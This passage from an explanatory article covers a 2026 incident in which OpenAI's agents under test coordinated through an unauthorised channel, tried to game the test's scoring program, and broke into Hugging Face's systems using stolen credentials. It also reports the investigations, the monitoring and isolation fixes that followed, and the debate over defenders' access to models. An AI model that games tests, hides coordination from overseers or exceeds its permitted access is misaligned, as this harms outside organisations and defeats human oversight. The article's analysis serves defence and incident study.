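METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An unreleased research model did most of the work, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents had already found a way to cheat on the test, and they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring program worked so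 that they could get it to accept the cheat.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that most of the agents already had an answer that its scoring program would have accepted. They had read about a stricter version of the test, which also checks how a model obtained the answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI considered the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks a main cause of the incident. It said it was expanding the training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification in such cases.

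OpenAI had also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests without recognising the wider problem.

METR's independent investigation covered only part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Almost all the records they studied came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded how far the break-in went and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The account of what happened inside OpenAI's network therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which had help from outside security advisers.

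Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI encrypted the research model's weights and blocked researchers from using them. It delayed its largest training runs and isolated its test systems more strictly. It also began to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

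OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so it is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar attack.

### Who gains

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Yoav Landman of JFrog, whose software contained one of the flaws the agents had exploited. He argued that the same ability that lets a model find new ways into a system will also let defenders find and close them first. Software makers have some advantages over attackers, because they have the source code and can scan a program and remove flaws before releasing it. Keeping source code secret helps less than it used to, since OpenAI's agents found flaws in Hugging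 Face's systems without seeing the code.

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they also fix it before attackers exploit it. They have to confirm the report, write and test a patch, and get it onto every affected computer. If a small project's volunteers can check ten reports a week and a model generates 100, the backlog grows by 90 a week. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then exploit it on computers that don't have the patch yet.

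Some computers go unpatched for months or years. Microsoft repaired the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Replacing a hospital scanner or a factory controller may be too expensive, and its manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. A model that makes old flaws easier to find and exploit helps attackers target such machines, but finding more flaws doesn't help owners who have no way to repair the software. Those owners can still disconnect the machines from the internet or restrict which computers can reach them.

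These older precautions also work against AI agents. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the agents' speed and independence were new but their methods were not. It recommended isolating programs that run untrusted code and giving each account as few permissions as possible. The agents' speed still matters, because an agent can perform thousands of actions if a company takes a weekend to answer an alarm.

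Defenders also need access to models that will help them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company.

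Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Nvidia used this case to argue that defenders need powerful open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such models may sometimes help attackers more than defenders, and that developers should test for this before release. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need a suitable model ready before an attack, but public weights aren't the only way to provide one. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. This access removes the refusals, but a company using a hosted model must still send its records to somebody else.

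Organisations that control their own code and can repair it quickly, such as Mozilla, have gained most clearly so far. Small open-source projects have gained less because they receive more reports than they can handle, and owners of equipment that nobody can patch are probably worse off. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can get into a working company's systems, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often they would succeed or whether attackers are gaining overall. AISI is adding active defenders to its simulated networks, which should give a better idea of how much a good defence still helps.
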